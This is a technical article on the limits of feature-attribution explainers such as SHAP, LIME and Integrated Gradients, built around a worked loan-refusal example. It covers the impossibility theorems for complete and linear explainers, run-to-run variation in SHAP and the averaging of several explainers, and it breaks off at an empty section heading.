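# After the impossibility results for feature attribution: combining explainers, explaining for one task, and querying the model directly

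## What feature attributions are and how they disagree

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output for a particular input by giving each input feature a score that represents its contribution to that output. An attribution is the list of these scores, and an explainer is a method that produces attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions applications including clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis. Lenders also use attributions to explain refusals to applicants.

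Take an invented bank whose model looks at three features: income, savings and existing debt. The bank measures each in steps above or below its average applicant, who therefore sits at (0, 0, 0). The model computes

$$f(x) = 5 + 2\min(\text{income}, \text{savings}) - 1.5 \times \text{debt}$$

and the bank lends to anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant with income 1, savings 3 and debt 2 scores 5 + 2 − 3 = 4, so the bank turns her down. One attribution of this decision is income +1, savings +1, debt −3. The scores add up to −1, which is the gap between her 4 and the average applicant's 5, and the natural reading is that debt sank the application while income and savings helped equally. But a second, equally respectable explainer gives income +2, savings 0, debt −3. Those scores also add up to −1. There is no noise here and no hidden machinery, since the whole model fits on one line. The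 two explainers simply make different comparisons.

### Four explainers and what they compare

The gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, is the oldest and simplest of the four explainers here. It is the slope of the output in each feature at the input, so it compares the input with inputs an infinitesimal step away. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to image classifiers as saliency maps. For the loan applicant it gives (2, 0, −1.5). Savings get a zero because her income is smaller than her savings, so a small change in savings has no effect, although losing all her savings would lower the output by two points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats this as a defect. Its example is the function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient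 is zero, even though moving from 0 to 2 produced the entire output.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of the input. It switches random subsets of the features off, records the model's output on each altered input $z$, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr).$$

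Here $z'$ is the binary vector recording which features stayed on, $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off with distance, and $\Omega$ penalises a $g$ with too many terms. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. So LIME compares the input with randomly altered versions of it and gives the most weight to the closest ones.

Turning a feature "off" can mean removing a word from a text or greying out a patch of an image. In the loan case, it means setting the feature to the average applicant's value. LIME's attributions also depend on $\sigma$, which the user picks. If $\sigma$ is so small that only alterations of a single feature carry any weight, LIME gives (2, 2, −3), because resetting either income or savings to the average lowers the score by two points. If all eight on-off combinations count equally, it gives (1, 1, −3).

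Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed as a repair for the plain gradient, needs a reference input $b$. It walks in a straight line from $b$ to $x$, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled in each feature:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha .$$

Income is always smaller than savings on the line from the average applicant to this one, so income is assigned the full two points and the result is (2, 0, −3).

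SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. In the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed, the players are features. Write $v(S)$ for the model's average output when the features in the set $S$ keep the input's values and the others take values from a reference distribution $\mu$. (Lundberg and Lee define $v$ by a conditional expectation; this simpler form follows if one treats the features as independent.) With $d$ features the score is

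$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The sum is equivalent to switching the features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes when feature $j$ is switched, and averaging that change over all possible orders. Savings add two points in the half of the orders where they come after income and nothing in the rest, so their average is 1. Income also gets 1, and the full attribution is (1, 1, −3).

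| Explainer | Income | Savings | Debt | Compares the applicant with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | −1.5 | inputs an infinitesimal step away |
| LIME, very small $\sigma$ | 2 | 2 | −3 | herself with one feature reset to average |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0 | −3 | every point on the line to the average applicant |
| SHAP | 1 | 1 | −3 | every mixture of herself and the average applicant |

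The $\min$ term comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who used it to contrast their own method with the Shapley method. They wrote that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

The reference input $b$ and the reference distribution $\mu$ play the same role, and both are usually called the baseline. Integrated Gradients usually uses a single point, such as a black image, while SHAP usually uses the training data or a sample of it. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents that absence. Choosing a baseline is therefore part of specifying the question. Suppose the bank compares its applicant with someone who has average income and debt but the same savings as her, 3. SHAP then attributes 2 to income and 0 to savings, although the model, the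 applicant and the explainer are unchanged.

Two properties of explainers matter for everything that follows. An explainer is complete if its scores always add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X).$$

An explainer is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The gradient is linear but not complete, and LIME is not complete in general. In the equal-weight version above, LIME's fitted model puts the applicant at 3.5 instead of 4. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that explainers that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at questions people routinely use them to answer.

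### Three sources of disagreement

In the loan example, the attributions disagree because different explainers were applied to one model. A single explainer can also give different results by chance. An exact SHAP score requires $2^{d-1}$ subsets per feature, so for all but small models the software samples, and two runs on the same model and input can return different lists. LIME samples too. The third source of disagreement is retraining. Two training runs on the same data can produce models that are about equally accurate but work differently inside, in which case two different attributions may both be faithful, each to its own model.

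These call for different remedies. More computing time shrinks sampling noise. It does nothing for the loan applicant, whose four attributions are all exact.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the first of these sources and were the first to measure it systematically, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Twenty-two said they almost always run several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. One described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The team recruited through the explainable-machine-learning groups of three companies, so these shares describe heavy users, not data scientists in general.

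What counted as a conflict was fairly specific. All but one of the 25 thought it pointless to compare raw scores across explainers, because the scores are in different units. They looked at which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign, and at whether one feature of interest outranked another. The team turned this into six measures. Four concern the top $k$ features by size of score:

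- feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ that both lists contain;
- rank agreement, the share that both contain in the same position;
- sign agreement, the share that both contain with the same sign;
- signed rank agreement, which requires position and sign to match.

The other two measures, Spearman's rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, apply to any chosen set of features. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order. The loan applicant example shows that the measured disagreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients depends a good deal on which measure is reported. With $k = 2$, both methods have income and debt as their top two features, with the same signs, so feature and sign agreement are 1. But the gradient ranks income first and Integrated Gradients ranks debt first, so rank agreement is 0. Over all three features,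 the rank correlation is 0.5 and pairwise agreement is two thirds.

The experiments covered four datasets: COMPAS (criminal defendants, seven features), German Credit (loan applicants, twenty features), a corpus of news sentences, and ImageNet photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. The six explainers were the four above (with SHAP in its sampling form, Kernel SHAP), SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and the product of gradient and input. The team either increased the sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing noticeably or used well over the recommended number of samples, so sampling noise cannot explain much of what they found.

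On a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on several defendants, meaning the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions. On news text, with $k = 11$, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

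On the tabular data, the disagreement was more orderly than the averages suggest. The gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but pairs across these two groups agreed poorly. We would expect this if much of the disagreement comes from definitions, because the first two methods report slopes, while the other two multiply slopes by a distance or a feature value. Krishna and colleagues also tried measures that give partial credit for near misses and found slightly less disagreement.

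In a second study, 25 participants, about half of them from the earlier interviews, looked at pairs of conflicting explanations from the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient-times-input in 7.0%. Their reasons were mostly general: a method had the better theory or the newer paper, its output matched intuition, or people use LIME and SHAP for tabular data. Of the 14 participants who reported meeting such conflicts in their own work, 86% resolve them by ad hoc rules or do not know how to. This result is suggestive, but the sample is too small for the exact percentage to be reliable.

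### One explainer, run five times

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that explanations can disagree even when they all come from the same explainer. The study used separate random seeds for training the model and for drawing SHAP's baseline sample, and varied one while holding the other fixed. The main experiments used a baseline of 100 training rows, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials, and ran each explanation five times, giving ten pairs of runs per input. The study covered five kinds of model and four tabular datasets, two small (German Credit and Diabetes, with under 1,000 rows each) and two large (ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, with about 45,000 each).

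Almost no two runs differed by more than the threshold the team had set using a model of random scores, as measured by the ordinary distance between score vectors. But the rankings often changed. For a transformer network adapted to tabular data, the set of top three features differed between two runs of SHAP on the same model and input in 28% of comparisons on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. When many features have small, similar scores, a tiny shift can reorder them.

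Those percentages count any change in which features made the list, even a harmless swap between the third and fourth. How often the top feature changed is more informative. It changed in only 4.4% of comparisons on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes, so most of the changes there were near the list's cutoff. On Give Me Some Credit it changed in 42.9%, so a borrower who asked twice for the main reason would have had a good chance of getting two different answers.

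Attributions can vary between runs even when the model is confident. The network gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no feature made the top three in more than three of five runs. One feature, the number of existing credits, ranked from second to eleventh. This was an extreme case; for the median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

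More computation can remove much of this variation. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the baseline sample from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the top-three changes from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using the entire training set brought them to roughly zero. On German Credit, about 9 to 13% remained for the neural networks even with the entire training set, because with 16 features SHAP must also sample the subsets $S$. One configuration on Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and five runs take five times as long.

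Replacing the random rows with cluster centres from the training data (the K-means option) takes little computation and makes SHAP far steadier from run to run. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the resulting top three features differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for randomly drawn rows. Hwang and colleagues point out that the compressed baseline changes the quantity being estimated. The runs can therefore agree with each other on attributions the user did not want, so agreement alone is not good evidence of quality.

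Changing the training seed instead also changed the explanations, generally more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets and less on the two large ones.

Researchers have responded to these problems in three ways. Some combine attributions into a consensus. Pirie's *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, for example, averages several explainers, giving more weight to those that are robust to small changes in the input. Others first choose a question and then pick or build an explanation that answers it, as Krishna and colleagues suggest at the end of their paper. The third approach, proposed by Bilodeau and colleagues, is to skip attribution, change the feature and run the model again to see how the output changes.

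## What the main impossibility theorem rules out

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both gave the refused loan applicant a score of −3 for debt. She would probably conclude that paying some of it off would help her, and in the original model it would. But suppose the bank replaces the term −1.5 × debt with one that falls from 0 at average debt to −3.5 at debt 1.5, then rises to −3 at debt 2, her current level. The model still outputs 4 for her and 5 for the average applicant. Both explainers still give debt −3, because for a term that involves only debt, they compute the term's value at her debt minus its value at average debt, and neither value has changed. Now, however, paying off a tenth of a step would lower her output from 4 to 3.9.

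Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this kind of problem is general. For any scores that a complete and linear explainer returns, there is a fairly simple model that has exactly those scores but does the opposite of what the user inferred. They posted the theorems in December 2022 and published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024.

### Turning a reading into a test

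Attributions come without instructions. One user takes a positive score to mean that more of the feature is better, while another ignores every score below some cutoff. To cover all such habits at once, Bilodeau and colleagues treat each as a hypothesis test. They start with a feature $j$, an input $x$ and a radius $\delta$, and ask how the model behaves while feature $j$ moves within the window $[x_j - \delta,\ x_j + \delta]$. The end-task then consists of two rival hypotheses about that behaviour:

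- In recourse, the null hypothesis is that the output rises with feature $j$ across the window, and the alternative is that it falls.
- In the spurious-feature test, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant as feature $j$ moves across the window, and the alternative is that it changes by a noticeable amount.

The applicant with the debt has a recourse question, and an engineer who suspects that an image classifier relies on a watermark has a spurious-feature question. The formal definition of the spurious-feature test requires the output to be zero under the null hypothesis, not merely unchanged. This makes little difference here, because adding a constant to a model doesn't change the scores that any complete and linear explainer gives. In the recourse test, the user only has to tell clear cases apart. A model whose output rises and then falls inside the window fits neither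 hypothesis, so misjudging it is not counted as an error.

A test is a function $h$ that takes the attribution $\Phi(f)$ and returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the user rejects the null hypothesis. The rule "if the score is negative, conclude that the output falls" is the $h$ that equals 1 for negative scores and 0 for the rest. Two numbers describe how good a test is:

$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_0} \bigl(1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr), \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

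Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. Both are worst-case values because each is an infimum over models. For specificity, the infimum is over $H_0$, the set of all models in the class for which the null hypothesis holds. A perfect test has specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1.

A user could ignore the attribution and reject the null hypothesis with probability $p$ by tossing a biased coin. Her sensitivity would be $p$ and her specificity $1 - p$. She could raise either one by changing $p$, but the two would always add up to 1. If she said "falling" 90% of the time, she would correctly identify 90% of the falling models but misclassify 90% of the rising ones.

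### The theorem and its two assumptions

The main result, Theorem 3.3 in the paper, is that for every complete and linear explainer, and every test $h$ that uses nothing but its attribution,

$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h).$$

The coin achieves the right-hand side of the inequality. If a test is right about every rising model at least 95% of the time, it is right about some falling model at most 5% of the time, and a user could get the same guarantee by tossing the coin instead of running the explainer. The inequality holds for any $h$, so no way of interpreting the scores can avoid this limit. The paper states the consequence for recourse and the spurious-feature test separately in Corollary 3.9.

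The theorem needs one assumption about the baseline and another about the models. The baseline must sometimes take values of feature $j$ that lie outside the window. Otherwise the model's behaviour outside the window could not affect the score, and the argument would fail. A single-point baseline inside the window can even settle the recourse question when the feature acts on its own, because the score is then the difference between two outputs in the window. The usual baselines reach well beyond a small window, so this assumption nearly always holds.

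The other assumption is that the model class is moderately rich, meaning that it can represent piecewise linear functions (straight segments joined end to end). Neural networks with ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, z)$ for a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs, easily satisfy this assumption, but a class that contains only straight lines does not.

### Bending the model where nobody is looking

Theorem 3.4 is a stronger statement that implies the inequality. For any behaviour near the input and any list of scores, the class contains a model that has both. The proof builds this model one feature at a time and shows what each of the explainer's two properties contributes.

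Consider a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Because the explainer is linear, feature $j$'s score depends on $f_j$ alone, so the other features cannot absorb any of it. And because the explainer is complete, that score must account for the whole gap between the output of $f_j$ at the input and its average over the baseline:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f_j(X_j).$$

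The first term depends only on the input. The second is an average over every value the baseline takes, most of which can be far from the input. One can therefore choose any behavior for $f_j$ inside the window, then adjust the slope of a straight segment outside it until the average produces the chosen score, leaving $f_j$ unchanged inside the window.

Readers can check a case with a single feature by hand. Let the input be $x = 0$, let the baseline be uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and let the window be $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Within the window, one model outputs the feature's value $t$, which rises with the feature, and another outputs $-t$, which falls. To the left of the window, each model stays constant at its value at the left edge. To the right, each continues linearly with slope −16.

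For the rising model, the area under the curve is $-0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.25$ on the left and 0 in the window, where the two halves cancel. On the right, the curve starts at 0.5 and falls steeply, which gives $0.25 - 16 \times 0.125 = -1.75$. The total is −2, and since the baseline is uniform over an interval of length 2, the average output is −1. For the falling model, the three areas are 0.25, 0 and −2.25, so the average is also −1. Both models output 0 at the input, so both get the score $0 - (-1) = 1$. A model that is flat at 0 until the right-hand edge of the window and then descends at the same slope also gets this score.

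| Behaviour in the window | Output at −1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Baseline average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises ($t$) | −0.5 | 0 | −7.5 | −1 | 1 |
| falls ($-t$) | 0.5 | 0 | −8.5 | −1 | 1 |
| constant (0) | 0 | 0 | −8 | −1 | 1 |

With only one feature, there is no credit to divide, so every complete explainer, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, returns 1 for all three models, and its output can't distinguish them. This failure doesn't depend on the disagreement between explainers described in the previous section. A user who checked that SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave the same answer would still not know the direction.

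The three models can share any score $c$, not just 1, if the slope −16 is replaced by $-16c$. With $c = 0$, the segments outside the window are flat, and a feature that moves the output by one unit across the window gets a score of zero. So a zero is no evidence that the feature is irrelevant, although an engineer looking for spurious features would like to read it that way. Keeping the rising behaviour in the window and varying $c$ also gives a family of models that are identical near the input but have every score from large negative to large positive.

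Suppose a model in $H_0$ and a model in $H_1$ have the same attribution $a$. The test depends only on $a$, so it rejects both with the same probability $h(a)$. Its specificity is therefore at most $1 - h(a)$ and its sensitivity at most $h(a)$, so their sum is at most 1.

This derivation uses only one pair of models. On its own, the inequality is therefore weaker than it sounds, because under a worst-case standard a single unusual pair is enough to make any test fail. Theorem 3.4 is stronger because it provides a pair for every attribution, so a user cannot assume that even large scores are safe.

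### Are the bad cases realistic?

The proof uses models built to defeat the explainer, and these may not resemble the models people use. *Sum-of-Parts (2023)*, which proposes networks whose explanations score groups of features instead of single ones, raises this concern. It argues that the theorem is unsurprising because a linear summary obviously cannot approximate a highly non-linear model. It contrasts the theorem with its own negative results, which concern very simple functions containing one group of correlated features.

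The non-linearity that the argument needs is modest, however. The rising model above is

$$f(t) = -0.5 + \max(0,\, t + 0.5) - 17\max(0,\, t - 0.5),$$

which is a ReLU network with two hidden units. The falling one needs two as well. The steep slope comes only from asking for a score as large as 1: a slope of −1.6 gives both models a score of 0.1, and slopes of zero give both a score of 0. And approximation is beside the point. Nobody expects one number to reproduce the curve. The user wants to know whether the curve is going up or down at one place, which is a single bit.

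The bends are unnecessary when the input is in the middle of a symmetric baseline, as it is here. Reflecting any one-feature model left to right, so that $f(t)$ becomes $f(-t)$, preserves the output at 0 and the baseline average, and therefore the score, but changes the sign of the slope at 0. The reflected model is as smooth and as simple as the original, so no smoothness assumption can make the sign of the score a reliable guide to the sign of the slope at such an input.

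The objection is stronger when the input is away from the baseline's average. If the model is a straight line and the input lies above that average, a positive score does mean that the output rises with the feature. How often the sign misleads for such inputs then depends on how much real models curve, which a worst-case theorem cannot show.

However, the score can often mislead even when the model is very smooth and as simple as a parabola. Suppose $f(t) = at + bt^2$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and the same uniform baseline on $[-1, 1]$. At the input 0.5, the score is $a/2 - b/12$ and the slope is $a + b$. The two have opposite signs about 30% of the time, which is better than a coin toss but still a poor basis for telling borrowers what to do.

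There is experimental evidence for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data and computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for features. They compared these scores with the networks' actual behavior on both end-tasks and plotted how much specificity a user has to give up for each gain in sensitivity. The diagonal of the plot represents random guessing.

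SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to the diagonal. The examples are recourse on Wine Quality, a tabular dataset, and the spurious-feature test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

The paper points out that a test's plain accuracy can exceed 50% even when the test is no better than guessing. This happens when one answer is much more common than the other. If the output is flat in feature $j$ for 80% of the network and input pairs, a user who always answers "flat" is right 80% of the time, with a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. So if a vendor reports that an explainer finds spurious features with 80% accuracy, the explainer may still be no better than guessing.

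The theorem is proved, but it concerns worst cases. The experiments test whether attributions are more reliable for networks trained in the usual way, and on these datasets they were not much more reliable. Networks trained repeatedly on the same data have a good deal in common, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated models would be, and a different choice of radius or of what counts as a noticeable change could shift the curves. Still, together with the two-unit network and the parabolas, the experiments make it hard to argue that the theorem matters only for contrived models. The burden now seems to be on anyone who wants to read direction or relevance from a SHAP score to show that it works for their kind of model.

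### The premises, and where each might give way

The theorem proves impossibility under certain conditions, four of which a user might hope to change.

The theorem assumes that the explainer is complete and linear, and exact Shapley values satisfy both conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)*, a taxonomy of explainers and the axioms they satisfy, adds that TreeSHAP, a fast version for decision trees, inherits all the Shapley axioms exactly, and that Kernel SHAP, the sampling version, equals exact SHAP only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Kernel SHAP's sampling error hardly helps, since it adds noise to a number that was already uninformative.

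"Linear" in that taxonomy is the Shapley axiom, under which the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. This differs slightly from the property in the theorem, though the two coincide when a feature the model does not use always gets a score of zero. Lundberg and Lee's conditional version of SHAP, which fills in missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones, can give such a feature a nonzero score. Suppose two features are always equal, both average zero, and the model is $f(x) = x_1$. Knowing either feature reveals the output, so conditional SHAP gives each of them $x_1/2$, although the second feature's own function is zero. Conditional SHAP is therefore not linear in the sense that Bilodeau and colleagues require, so their theorem does not cover it.

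That gap is of limited help, because the conditional and ordinary versions are the same when there is only one feature, and both fail on the three models in the table. The gradient and LIME fall outside the theorem for a better reason. They are not complete, so they need not account for the model's behavior far from the input, but this does not show that they succeed.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for rich model classes using a different approach. They ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be, and answer by comparing two sets of functions. The first contains every function in the class that agrees with the model's prediction at the input. The second contains only those functions in the first set that would also have received the same explanation. They call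 the explanation informative if the second set has lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise.

By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. The gradient is uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative when both the slopes and the curvature are low. The gradient can be uninformative even though it gives the exact slope at the input, because Günther and colleagues measure how far an explanation determines the whole function. Bilodeau and colleagues instead ask whether it gives the right answer to one stated question. The richness of the model class is decisive under both standards, which is good evidence that its importance doesn't depend on the choice of standard.

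Giving it up requires someone to know that the model is simple, and the people who most want an explanation usually face a complex one. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could vouch for the simplicity or robustness of their models, and they doubt that explanations without such assurances can satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. A borrower would then have to trust the bank's assurance about its model as well as the attribution.

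In the theorem, the user sees only the attribution, so $h$ takes one list of scores, computed at one input. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) loosens this restriction and obtains a much more positive result for conditional SHAP. It proves that SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis test exactly when the models contain no feature interactions, meaning that each is a sum of one-feature functions once one allows for correlations in the data. This is consistent with the example above, where SHAP fails on models with only one feature, and so no interactions. In that example the user sees the score at a single input, whereas *InstaSHAP* treats a feature's SHAP score as a function over all inputs and gives the user the whole function.

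In the one-feature case it is easy to see why that is enough. The score at any input $x$ is $f(x)$ minus a constant, so the difference between the scores at two inputs equals the difference between the outputs:

$$\phi(x) - \phi(x') = f(x) - f(x').$$

A user who computes SHAP at 0 and at 0.1 learns whether the model's output is rising, because she has used a second input. She could learn the same thing with much less computation by running the model itself at 0 and 0.1.

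This also limits a check that Enouen and Liu recommend, which is to train a generalised additive model (a sum of one-feature functions) on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy, they write, SHAP explanations for that dataset can generally be trusted. The check does detect interactions that SHAP blurs together, but it doesn't justify reading a direction from a single score, because the rising and falling models in the table are both additive and would pass.

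Günther and colleagues show that an explanation can also become informative if it comes with a guarantee that it holds throughout a region around the input, not just at the input. The simplest addition to an attribution is direct access to the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user who can run the model on enough changed inputs can beat guessing.

The theorem applies to questions about the model's behaviour near the input. Both end-tasks concern the window around the input, and the proof works by changing the model outside it. The theorem doesn't rule out correct answers to questions about the baseline itself. In the loan example, the applicant could ask how much lower her output is than it would be if she had average debt and everything else stayed the same. The score of −3 answers that correctly for both the straight debt term and the jagged one. Someone reviewing the decision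 might want that answer, but an applicant deciding whether to pay off a tenth of a step this month needs to know how the output changes near her current debt.

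## Combining several explainers on one model

People who get conflicting attributions often run several explainers and look for what the results have in common. A consensus attribution formalizes this by merging the results into one. The idea comes from prediction, where averaging several models usually beats picking one at random. A user who doesn't know which explainer to trust may hope that the explainers' errors cancel in the same way. Averaging does reduce noise, but it does not get around the theorem in the previous section, and the usual mathematical argument for averaging holds whatever one takes the right answer to be.

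### From four lists to one

The user runs the explainers, puts their scores on a common scale, gives each explainer a weight, averages the scores or lets the explainers vote, and reports the result. The refused loan applicant already has four attributions. Their units differ, because the gradient measures points per step of a feature and the others measure points, so averaging the raw numbers would make little sense. One common fix is to divide each list by the sum of its absolute scores. With equal weights, this gives:

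| Explainer | Income | Savings | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.57 | 0 | −0.43 |
| LIME, very small $\sigma$ | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0 | −0.60 |
| SHAP | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.51 |

The consensus scores are hard to interpret, although their ranking of debt first, then income, then savings looks sensible. Before rescaling, each explainer's score for savings described a specific comparison that anyone could check by running the model. It is not clear what one would run to check the consensus score of 0.12. The consensus is also no longer complete, because its scores add up to about −0.03 while the gap between the applicant and the average is −1.

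Rescaling can discard negative scores as well as units. Rieger and Hansen (2019) kept only the positive scores on ImageNet photographs and rescaled each heatmap so that its pixels summed to one in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, an early study of combining explainers. Dropping the negative scores made little difference to their benchmarks, and it may be harmless when the question is which part of a photograph the network relies on. But it makes the explanation unsuitable for recourse, because the applicant needs to know whether a feature raised or lowered the model's score.

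The simplest choice is to weight every explainer equally. Rieger and Hansen also tried dividing each pixel's average score by the standard deviation of the explainers' scores there, plus a constant, so that pixels on which the explainers disagree count for less. They set the constant to ten times the typical standard deviation, so a pixel with typical disagreement loses only about 9% of its score compared with one on which all the explainers agree. This small difference probably explains why the two versions performed almost identically in their tests.

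Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, want explanations to have low sensitivity (nearby inputs with the same output get similar explanations), high faithfulness (the scores of a set of features track the change in output when those features are reset) and low complexity (a few features carry most of the total score). Averaging explanations can make them more complex. If one explainer returns (−1, 0) and another (0, 1), each gives a score to only one feature, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), spreads the score evenly over two. Bhatt and colleagues therefore search between the explanations for a simpler mixture. On one handwritten digit, they reduced the entropy of the scores, their measure of complexity, from 3.69 for the best single explainer to 3.21. This makes the scores easier to read but adds no information about the model, because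 entropy depends only on the scores.

A more ambitious scheme fits new weights for every prediction. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose weights $w_i$ that are non-negative and sum to 1 so as to minimise a measure of quality. One such measure is infidelity. It blurs a random fifth of the image, compares the resulting fall in the model's output with the sum of the scores in the blurred region, and averages the squared difference over many regions:

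$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x_I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $I$ marks the blurred pixels, $x_I$ is the image after blurring, and $\phi$ is the attribution. When $\phi$ is a weighted average of known attributions, this is a quadratic function of the weights, which standard software can minimize. Decker and colleagues do the same for sensitivity, or for both measures together. They estimate the weights from only 50 random perturbations and prove that the loss from using $m$ perturbations instead of infinitely many shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$.

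### An argument that works for every target

The usual justification for averaging is an identity. Let $a_i$ be the attributions, $w_i$ weights that sum to 1, $\bar a$ the weighted average, and $t$ the true attribution, whatever that may be. Then

$$\sum_i w_i \lVert a_i - t\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar a - t\rVert^2 + \sum_i w_i \lVert a_i - \bar a\rVert^2 .$$

The identity follows from writing $a_i - t$ as $(a_i - \bar a) + (\bar a - t)$, expanding the square, and taking the weighted average. The cross term is $2(\bar a - t)\cdot\sum_i w_i(a_i - \bar a)$, which is zero because deviations from a weighted average cancel. The squared error of the average is therefore the members' average squared error minus their spread. Since the spread is never negative, the average's squared error never exceeds the members' average squared error, and the gap is larger when the members disagree more.

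Rieger and Hansen derive this for equal weights, assuming that a "true" explanation exists. Decker and colleagues prove a version for a family of quality measures and note that Krogh and Vedelsby obtained a similar result for neural network ensembles in 1994.

The loan applicant's savings show how little we can learn about attributions from the identity. SHAP gives savings 1 point, Integrated Gradients gives 0, and LIME with a very small $\sigma$ gives 2. The three attributions average 1 point, and their spread is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

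| Value taken as the truth | Members' average squared error | Squared error of the average | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average over orders) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0 (effect of a small change) | 1.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 (effect of resetting savings to average) | 1.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −10 (nothing in particular) | 121.67 | 121 | 0.67 |

The gain is the same in every row because the spread does not depend on $t$. Averaging yields this gain even if the truth is −10, which corresponds to nothing in the model. So the identity gives no reason to think that the explainers estimate the right quantity, or even the same one.

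This hardly matters in forecasting, because tomorrow's temperature will have one definite value, but a prediction may have several defensible explanations. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives cases where the Shapley values are one correct explanation and a minimal sufficient subset, the smallest set of features that is enough for the prediction, is another. Our applicant is such a case if "enough" means that the decision stands when the other features are set to their averages. Her debt alone is enough for a refusal, since she would score 2 with average income and savings. The minimal sufficient subset therefore leaves out income and savings, while SHAP gives each of them a point.

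The identity also compares the average with the typical member, not with the best one. If the truth is 0, for example, Integrated Gradients is exactly right and the average is off by one point. Bhatt and colleagues prove a similar bound and conclude that "by aggregating, we do better than when using one explanation function alone", but their bound supports this only if the alternative is picking an explainer at random.

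### How averages perform on image benchmarks

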